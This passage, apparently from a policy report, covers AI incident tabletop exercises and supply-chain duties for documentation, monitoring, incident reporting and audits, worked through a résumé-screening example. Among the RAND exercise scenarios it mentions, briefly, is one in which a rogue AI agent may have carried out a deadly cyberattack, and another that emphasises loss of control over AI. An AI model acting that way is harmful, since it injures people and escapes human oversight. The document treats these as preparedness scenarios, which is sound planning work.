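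### How an exercise works

Organisers first brief participants on their roles, their authority and how they can communicate. They then introduce *injects*, new facts that move the story forward. According to *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), some injects require participants to produce something, such as a report for management, while others only provide information that becomes useful later. Injects also let a group work through weeks of an incident in a few hours.

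*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format that RAND, a US research organisation, uses with groups of ten to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the group discusses what to recommend. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the participants look back at their first decisions. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several sessions and write a review of the judgements participants struggled with and the capabilities and plans they lacked.

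An exercise tests who notices a problem, who has the authority to act, who must be told, and which contract or law applies. If the vendor's manager says "we would warn our customers", the facilitator can ask who would write the message and where the list of addresses is. The exercise cannot show how often a model fails, because the organisers invented the failure. It also cannot show that a backup works, because participants only describe what they would do. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* cites advice to hold a discussion first and a practical drill later. The vendor could follow its discussion by trying to restore an old version of the model on a test system.

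### Exercises about attacks and catastrophes

In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident involving an AI system. OpenAI, IBM and Palantir took part alongside the FBI and the National Security Agency (CyberScoop, 2024).

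CISA used the results to draft a playbook for sharing information. It then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The finished playbook, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Testing the draft on deployers was a good idea because they could find the steps that would not work for them. But CISA seems to have published little about what participants got wrong, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exercises improved the playbook.

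In February 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held an exercise in which 200 professionals from 70 companies discussed two incidents (ANSSI, *AI & Cyber*, 2025). In one, criminals exploited a flaw in an open-source model and stole data through an office assistant. In the other, a foreign state corrupted an airport's video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system. The participants named the division of responsibility between AI suppliers and customers as one of eight main issues.

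Participants also found that an update, the usual remedy for faulty software, can cause new problems. According to ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a new version of a model can disrupt the fine-tuning that customers have added. Suppliers could instead strengthen the filters around the model or temporarily replace it. The summary is inconsistent about whether companies need new crisis plans. It calls for a significant overhaul, but a few paragraphs later concludes that existing plans need only take account of AI. This may be because it merges the discussions of several groups.

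*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND and its partners ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government had some leverage over the developer, but acting against the developer meant admitting its own failure. It lost that leverage in the second turn, when a competitor released an open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards.

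The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to demand more information, but only from developers that want public money, so they would do little about an open-weight model from a company that doesn't.

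RAND's largest series of exercises on a single AI scenario concerned a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to pursue dangerous users, a choice much like the one between upstream and downstream duties. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help regardless of which AI model, if any, had produced the virus.

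Another RAND scenario shows how much a response can depend on knowing the cause. Smith and colleagues told participants that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. An attack by China seemed to call for military preparations against China, while one by a rogue AI agent called for rapid cooperation with China. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Companies that find a fault in a shared product can do the same while they argue about who caused it.

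### Australia's 60-minute exercises

Most businesses will never hold an exercise like these. *Test your scenario* (2026), a free guide from the Australian government's National AI Centre, is for three to five people with no technical knowledge. They spend ten minutes on the briefing, ten on a first discussion, 30 on new developments in the scenario and ten on agreeing on actions. The three scenarios concern a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false citations.

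The guide focuses on unclear accountability, supplier risk and similar management problems. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The group should finish with up to three priority issues and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months. A firm with one personnel manager could manage this. But the format is designed for a single organisation, so the employer has to guess what its vendor would do, and that guess may be what needs testing.

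### An exercise on a model update

An exercise for the résumé-screening product should include the model developer, vendor, integrator and employer. Each should bring its real contracts, so that any gaps found while working through the invented incident are real ones.

Suppose the developer updates its model and the vendor's product switches to the new version automatically. The facilitator gives each company only the evidence it would have in practice. The vendor sees scores and the date of the update, but not applicants' ages. The employer has complaints, and it has applicants' ages on a separate form. The integrator, whose contract has ended, knows how to match the forms to the scores and how to turn off the automatic rejection letters.

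| | Stage 1: a complaint | Stage 2: a possible cause | Stage 3: the combined figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | A well-qualified applicant aged 58 complains about a rejection | The vendor sees that scores changed on the day of the update | The pass rate for applicants over 50 has fallen from 20 to 12 per cent across all customers, and the developer will withdraw the old version in ten days |
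| Employer | Should it stop automatic rejections, and who can order that? | May it share applicants' ages with the vendor? | Should it reconsider people it has already rejected? |
| Integrator | Who will pay it to investigate? | May it match ages to scores? | Should it check its other clients' systems? |
| Vendor | Is this a fault or a single bad decision? | Should it warn its other 39 customers before it knows the cause? | Should it return to the old version? |
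| Developer | Does it know that anyone uses the model for hiring? | What will it reveal about the update? | Will it keep the old version available? |

As with career gaps, one employer has too few applicants to tell on its own whether the pass rate for older applicants has fallen. Perhaps 12 of its 50 applicants a month are over 50, and even at the old pass rate, at most one of them would pass in about 27 per cent of months. Across all 40 customers, the number of older applicants who passed would fall from about 96 a month to 58, so about 38 people would lose the chance of an interview for each month of delay.

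Even the combined figures would not prove that the update was the cause, since older applicants might have applied for more competitive jobs that month. The vendor could check by scoring the same résumés with both versions, but only if the developer keeps the old one, which a standard contract may not require. The exercise would probably also reveal that nobody had agreed to tell the employer about updates, that the personnel manager could not stop the rejection letters without the integrator, and that no contract allowed the companies to combine ages with scores.

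The law would also give the participants little help. The EU's duty to suspend a risky system does not apply until December 2027, and Colorado's upcoming duty to tell customers about material updates would help little if the vendor had not yet tested the new version. In both places, the companies could sensibly start by stopping the automatic rejections, saving the logs and having a recruiter read the affected applications, since these steps make sense whatever caused the problem.

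### Whether exercises improve performance

No published study seems to have tested whether companies that hold AI tabletop exercises handle later incidents better. Emergency services and hospitals have used tabletop exercises for much longer. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* attributes their popularity to their flexibility and to teams being able to rehearse without the logistics of a full-scale exercise, but these reasons don't show that the exercises work.

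Studies of how much people learn from tabletop exercises have mixed results. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors' scores on medical knowledge barely changed, from 63 to 64 per cent, but their self-rated confidence rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. This is slightly worrying, because people who feel ready without knowing more may prepare less. Nurses' average knowledge scores, however, rose from 11.4 to 16.7 in *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*. Staff of care homes and similar institutions also reported gains in *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, but only 30 of the 52 participants completed both questionnaires, and those who learned least may have been the least likely to complete them.

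These studies measured people shortly before and after an exercise, not in a later emergency. Larger projects have a similar weakness. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) drew lessons from 31 exercises, using participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms and after-action reports. A 2025 review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found only 15 studies that met its criteria among 439 search results and earlier studies. Better evidence would be hard to get because real emergencies are rare and organisations that hold exercises may be better prepared in other ways.

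Finding gaps in an organisation's plans is a stronger reason to hold an exercise than teaching individuals. If the vendor discovers that nobody can restore the old model, and someone then fixes the problem, the exercise has been useful even if the participants forget everything else. The companies can check whether the exercise helped by holding a surprise drill six months later, in which an observer times how long the vendor takes to reach all 40 customers.

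*Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* reviews lessons that emergency planners have also learned about designing exercises. After an Irish exercise with more than 200 participants, the organisers advised against testing too many things at once and warned that agencies easily become confused about their roles. Another study in the review concluded that two hours was too short for an exercise to be really effective. RAND's format lasts two hours and Australia's lasts one, so both may be better at revealing problems than at solving them.

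### Who chooses the scenario and who is missing

Organisers influence the findings when they choose the scenario. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. Their participants then asked for a plan against rogue AI agents, which is useful advice for such an event but isn't evidence that it is likely. A vendor might prefer a scenario in which the developer is at fault. To limit this influence, the companies could take turns choosing the scenario, or start from real complaints and from scenarios written by people outside the industry.

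The results also depend on who takes part. Of the 50 people in the four exercises Smith and colleagues describe, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials or staff. One session had only one person from government. The participants concluded that they would need help from AI labs and from companies that make and run robots and other connected machines. The participant list has no category for people from those companies, so the participants were partly guessing about what a company could shut down and how quickly.

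People affected by AI systems are usually absent too. The Australian guide asks the group to consider how it would involve job applicants but does not suggest inviting any. In the model-update exercise, the four companies might spend an hour on who pays for the investigation and never discuss whether to tell rejected applicants. Someone from an organisation for older workers could play the applicant and ask when applicants will hear and whether the job is still open.

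Even participants may not speak freely. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* lists unequal power and hierarchy among the barriers to good exercises. Australia's guide advises facilitators to set a no-blame rule, which should help colleagues but is less reassuring to companies that might sue each other. A start-up may also hesitate to criticise the developer it depends on.

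### Turning findings into duties

Participants in a tabletop exercise can agree on every gap it reveals and then fix none of them. ANSSI states that the recommendations from its exercise bind neither the participants nor the organisers. Companies may avoid writing down the gaps they find, since a record of them could help a rejected applicant in court. They could keep the discussion confidential but list each agreed action, with a named person responsible and a deadline, in a separate document that customers or a regulator can see.

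Contracts are the most direct way to make the findings binding. After the model-update exercise, the vendor could promise employers 30 days' notice of a new model and ask the developer to keep the old version available for 90 days after releasing a new one. The employer could pay the integrator a small yearly fee to answer urgent calls, or learn to turn off the rejection letters itself. All four could agree in advance how to compare applicants' ages with their scores without sharing names. A large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for a start-up, but the vendor would still know to test each update before the old version is withdrawn.

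The results should also be used to update impact assessments. If the employer's assessment relies on a manager stopping the product within a day, but the exercise shows that this takes a week, the employer should correct the assessment and estimate how many people the product could reject in that week. Every company needs brief instructions for the next incident. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends playbooks that set out each organisation's tasks according to its role in the supply chain, including when to report an incident and to whom. For the screening product, the employer's instructions could begin with the name and telephone number of the person who can stop the rejection letters.

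## Documentation, monitoring and incident reports

Incident instructions are useful only if somebody notices that the product has gone wrong and tells a company that can repair it. NTIA wanted information about intended uses to go downstream, and reports of changes and actual effects to come back upstream so that developers could adjust the system. In a chain like the screening product's, both have to pass through the vendor, and each company along the way may have reasons to withhold information.

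### One fault in both directions

Suppose, as in the earlier assessments, that the developer's model takes 4 points off the score of a résumé with a two-year gap, and that the vendor's instructions reduce this penalty to 1 point. The developer then updates the model, the instructions stop working and the penalty returns to 4 points. Across the vendor's 40 customers, the number of people who lose the chance of an interview rises from 30 to 120 a year.

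| Step | What the next person needs to know | Why the information may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to vendor | The 4-point penalty and the date of the update | The developer never tested résumés, or announces only "improved reasoning" |
| Vendor to employer | The remaining penalty and the change of model | The vendor fears losing the customer |
| Employer to applicant | That software scored the application | The rejection letter gives no reasons |
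| Applicant to employer | That a good candidate was rejected | The applicant doesn't know that the gap mattered |
| Employer to vendor | Pass rates and complaints | Three lost interviews a year look like chance |
| Vendor to developer | Scores before and after the update | The vendor repairs its own product and tells nobody |

The upstream flow is probably weaker, because it starts with people who have each seen only one rejection letter. The last step is easy to overlook. If the vendor quietly rewrites its instructions, its own applicants are safe again, but other vendors that use the same model may never hear of the fault.

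### What developers must tell vendors

In the EU, European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the developer's side of the exchange. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must write documentation for companies that intend to build on it, and keep it up to date. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

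- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution;
- how the model works with other hardware and software, and what a company needs to integrate it;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer selected them.

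Most of this information would help an engineer connect the model, but it would not reveal a penalty for career gaps. The list omits test results, which Article 53 requires the developer to record in a separate file that only regulators can request. The general standard goes further than the list, so the vendor could still argue that it needs the career-gap result to understand the model's limitations. That argument seems sound, but it helps only if the developer has run the test.

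Developers can also withhold trade secrets, and the Act's exemption for most open-source models covers this documentation too. The amendments in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) strengthen the vendor's position somewhat. They add fines for suppliers that breach the Act's separate duty to agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system.

### How much developers disclose

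Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 large developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough. The average was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These are the averages for some of the areas:

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for downstream companies and users | 75% |
| Acceptable use policies | 69% |
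| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Impact, such as who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Usage data, such as the amount and types of use | 25% |

Developers are much more open about their rules than about how customers use their models. All 13 developers published permitted and prohibited uses, but none published detailed usage statistics for its main model. Only four published the results of pre-release risk evaluations at the time of release.

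The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024, but this exaggerates the change in companies' conduct, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent in a year, which is more convincing evidence that their conduct changed.

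A high score also doesn't prove that a developer knows how customers use its model. Writer, which sells to businesses, scored 100 per cent for usage data and IBM scored 80 per cent. Yet Wan and colleagues note that both companies say they lack information from deployers about how much they use the models and for what purposes. A developer earns credit on the index if it admits such a gap and names whoever has the information. This is a fair way to score honesty, but it means that a duty to publish would not be enough, because someone downstream must first send the developer the information.

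AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a similar project in which Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, examined how 13 model providers share usage information and report incidents. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. A vendor seeking the same information about its own supplier would also have to search extensively.

### What a developer can see after release

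The amount a developer can find out for itself depends mainly on who runs the model.

| | Developer runs the model | Another company hosts it | Customer downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Visible, unless the contract forbids keeping them | Usually visible only to the host, if anyone | Invisible |
| Amount of use | Known | Known if the host shares it | Downloads at most |
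| Customer | The vendor, but seldom the employer | Often unknown | Usually unknown |
| Cut-off and final decision | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repair | The developer can change the model | The host must install a new version | Each customer must install a new version |

A developer that runs its own model could at least use software to count the requests to rank people, without anyone reading the résumés. Anthropic has published a study of the topics in a million consumer conversations, which partly explains its above-average score of 60 per cent for usage data.

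For open-weight models, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests getting usage data from the companies that distribute them. Sites that offer models for download could report the number of downloads, and hosting companies could report the number of queries or users. This is sensible because developers may be unable to track use themselves. But download counts are a crude measure of use, since one copy might score a million résumés while a thousand others sit unused. Neither download counts nor the hosting companies' figures would show whether a model penalizes applicants for career gaps.

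### Monitoring and serious incidents in the EU

In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) argue that companies should monitor outcomes continuously after release, because many harms cannot be predicted during development. They want developers, vendors, users, civil society groups and volunteers to take part. Article 72 of the AI Act puts the main duty on the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor. The vendor must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data, some of it from deployers, on the system's performance throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the rules for recruitment apply.

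Serious incidents have their own procedure. The text on Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page and the deployer's duties in Article 26 together produce this sequence:

1. The employer identifies a serious incident and immediately tells the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the regulator.
2. The vendor reports to the national regulator once it finds a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
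3. The vendor investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. The regulator takes appropriate measures within seven days of the vendor's report. National authorities must also notify the Commission.

The Council of the European Union reasons that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Vendors of recruitment software should therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027, even though lawmakers did not formally postpone Articles 72 and 73 along with the main high-risk rules.

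The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes on the vendor's duties. This rule is harsh on a firm with one personnel manager, who cannot investigate a product whose workings are secret.

The draft also makes it unlikely that anyone would report the career-gap penalty. A breach of fundamental rights would count as a serious incident only if it significantly interfered with those rights on a large scale. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. A penalty for career gaps might qualify if it fell mainly on women, but an employer that wrongly rejects three people a year doesn't see a large-scale problem. Only the vendor could add up all 120 cases, and it can't do so if every employer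 decides that three cases are too few to report.

The Commission reasonably wants to keep regulators from receiving too many trivial reports. The reporting threshold would do less damage if it applied only to the vendor's reports to the regulator. Employers could send the vendor their pass rates every month, whether or not anything seemed wrong.

Before telling the authorities, the vendor must also not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates. A vendor that wants to return to the old model should therefore save the logs and current settings, inform the regulator and then switch. The draft does not require it to wait for permission.

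The draft does not describe the vendor telling the model developer about the fault. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must itself report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it can report only those it hears about. The developer might learn of the fault through the national regulator and the Commission, but a clause in the vendor's contract requiring the vendor to notify the developer would be quicker.

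### State laws and public databases

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report incidents, but these reports would not include the penalty either, because they concern events such as a loss of control that injures someone. In California, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Regulators may learn something about rare disasters from these reports but will learn very little about ordinary products.

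Anyone can consult the public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions, which usually rest on news stories, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically. The vendor could search both databases for failures of similar products before it wrote its tests. The databases are poor evidence of how often AI causes harm, because they do not record how many people used each system without trouble. They also miss harms that the news doesn't report, so a death linked to a chatbot is more likely to appear than a lost interview.

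### Whether reports arrive and lead to repairs

There seems to be no reliable estimate of the share of AI incidents that go unreported. In medicine, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. Doctors are trained to recognise side effects and have had official reporting systems for decades, so it would be surprising if employers did better at reporting AI incidents.

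A vendor with many customers can learn of a fault even if most of them don't report it. Suppose each of the 40 employers has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the penalty and reporting it within a year. The chance that the vendor receives no report is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 per cent. There is also a 27 per cent chance that it receives only one report, which it could easily dismiss as a single bad decision. Collecting regular figures from all 40 would be far more reliable than waiting for complaints.

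Some evidence suggests that public reports lead to repairs. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested face-analysis software from three companies that an earlier audit had publicly criticised. The software's error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the earlier audit had not covered had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The three criticised companies are a small sample and might have improved anyway, but the comparison suggests that publicity helped. Outsiders could measure this fault and repeat the test, which would be harder with a product that only employers can use.

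Attention can also fade. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in their index, disclosed in 2024, but not in 2025, how much computing and energy it used in training.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Checking whether the penalty falls more heavily on disabled people or an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to those groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. A new Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the other 2026 amendments, lets providers of high-risk systems use it when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must protect the data, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and not pass them to anyone else. Deployers may use such data under similar conditions.

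The last condition protects applicants but prevents employers from sending individual records to the vendor for comparison, which would be the most obvious way to cooperate. A good alternative is for each employer to count its own records and send only totals, such as "30 applicants with gaps, three passed". The vendor can add up the totals from 40 employers without seeing any names. A total for a group of one reveals that person's result, so employers could combine several months of figures for very small groups before sending them.

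Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies often suggest. IBM received every available point in the index for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral received none. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, so other companies might lose more by disclosing as much. Still, the developer could reveal the size of the career-gap penalty without revealing how it trained the model. More sensitive material could go to an independent auditor, who would give the vendor only the findings.

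### Auditing together

NTIA's question 15(c) concerned joint audits and liability waivers. In one answer, Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that each company be responsible for its own contribution and pass on documents, test results and contractual promises for the next company to rely on. This divides the work neatly, but someone also has to test the parts together, because separate checks can miss faults that arise between components, such as an update that stops a vendor's instructions from working.

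For the screening product, a joint audit could work as follows:

1. The vendor gives an independent auditor the product, its instructions and the version number of the model.
2. The auditor runs paired résumés through the product and reports the penalty to all customers.
3. Each employer supplies its cut-off and its totals, and the auditor works out how many of its applicants the penalty affects.
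4. The vendor and the employer each receive a list of repairs with deadlines, and the auditor repeats the tests afterwards.

Suppose a full audit costs 20,000, of which 15,000 pays for work on the product that is the same for every customer. Separate audits for 40 employers would cost 800,000. One shared audit of the product, plus a local check for each employer at 5,000, would cost 215,000. Each employer would still get results for its own applicants, which many employers that relied on a vendor's audit under New York City's hiring law did not get.

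The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) asks the government to scrutinise the "no audit" clauses that companies use to stop customers and researchers from testing their products. It also proposes a narrow "safe harbor" for good-faith audits. This would protect companies only if they were willing to act on the results, as under US law on credit discrimination.

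A waiver without that condition would let a vendor commission an audit, ignore it and owe applicants nothing. Legal privilege, which Workday used to withhold its bias tests, can also protect a company that corrects nothing. A safe harbour that ended if the vendor missed a repair deadline would encourage both testing and repairs.

An audit also depends on logs, and each company holds only some of them. The developer may have the text of each request, the vendor has the score and the instructions, and the employer has the cut-off and the final decision. A random reference number attached to each application would let an auditor match these records without using names. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a lawsuit like Mobley's lasts far longer, so the companies should agree by contract who keeps which logs, for how long, and who must preserve them after a complaint.

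Large buyers can insist on such terms. The working group suggested that US agencies hire an independent evaluator at the same time as they buy an AI tool, using a purchasing arrangement that the Defense Department had developed. The White House budget office asked for less in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, which told agencies to secure the ability to monitor and test what they buy and to restrict vendors' use of government data for training. In memorandum M-26-04, issued that December, it told agencies that buy language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guidance and a way for users to send feedback. This is a modest version of NTIA's two flows. A small employer cannot dictate such terms, but it may benefit if vendors offer every customer the documents they prepare for the government.

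### Duties that change after release

A developer can limit the damage from an unexpected fault by releasing a model to a few users first. Seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed that they release models in stages. Google, for instance, may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, then to a small portion of its users. It may also add countries and languages gradually.

As with tests before release, the first stages have to be large enough to reveal the fault. It takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Somebody also has to check the results, because a lower score for a career gap does not look like an error. Staged release suits hosted models best. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still offer it as a hosted service for a few months first.

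Updates need similar care. All 13 companies published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A vendor that relies on the log learns of a change only after the developer has made it. To test its instructions in time, the vendor needs continued access to the old version and advance notice, which Colorado's new law may not require from the company that trained the model.

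The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed method for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to its device, but it can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

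The screening vendor could write a similar plan. It might allow a new underlying model only if the average penalty for a career gap is at most 1 point on 2,000 paired résumés, and no group's pass rate falls by more than 2 percentage points when the old and new models score the same applications. The update in the example would fail the first test, so the vendor would keep the old model while it rewrote its instructions.

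Under the AI Act, as under the FDA's rules, a vendor can make changes without a new assessment if it planned for them in the original one. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas vendors of recruitment software generally carry out the AI Act assessment themselves. A vendor could set the limits on planned changes so loosely that almost any update would pass. Publishing those limits would at least let customers compare vendors.

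A plan for changes to the product does not cover changes in how people use it. Suppose a clinic uses the model from the earlier dosage example mostly for appointments. If staff come to trust it and the share of questions about drug doses rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the overall failure rate roughly quadruples, to 0.59 per cent, although nobody has changed the software. The clinic could agree to reassess the model whenever dosage questions exceed 5 per cent of the total. Software can count those questions, so the reassessment can begin before anyone recognises the new danger.
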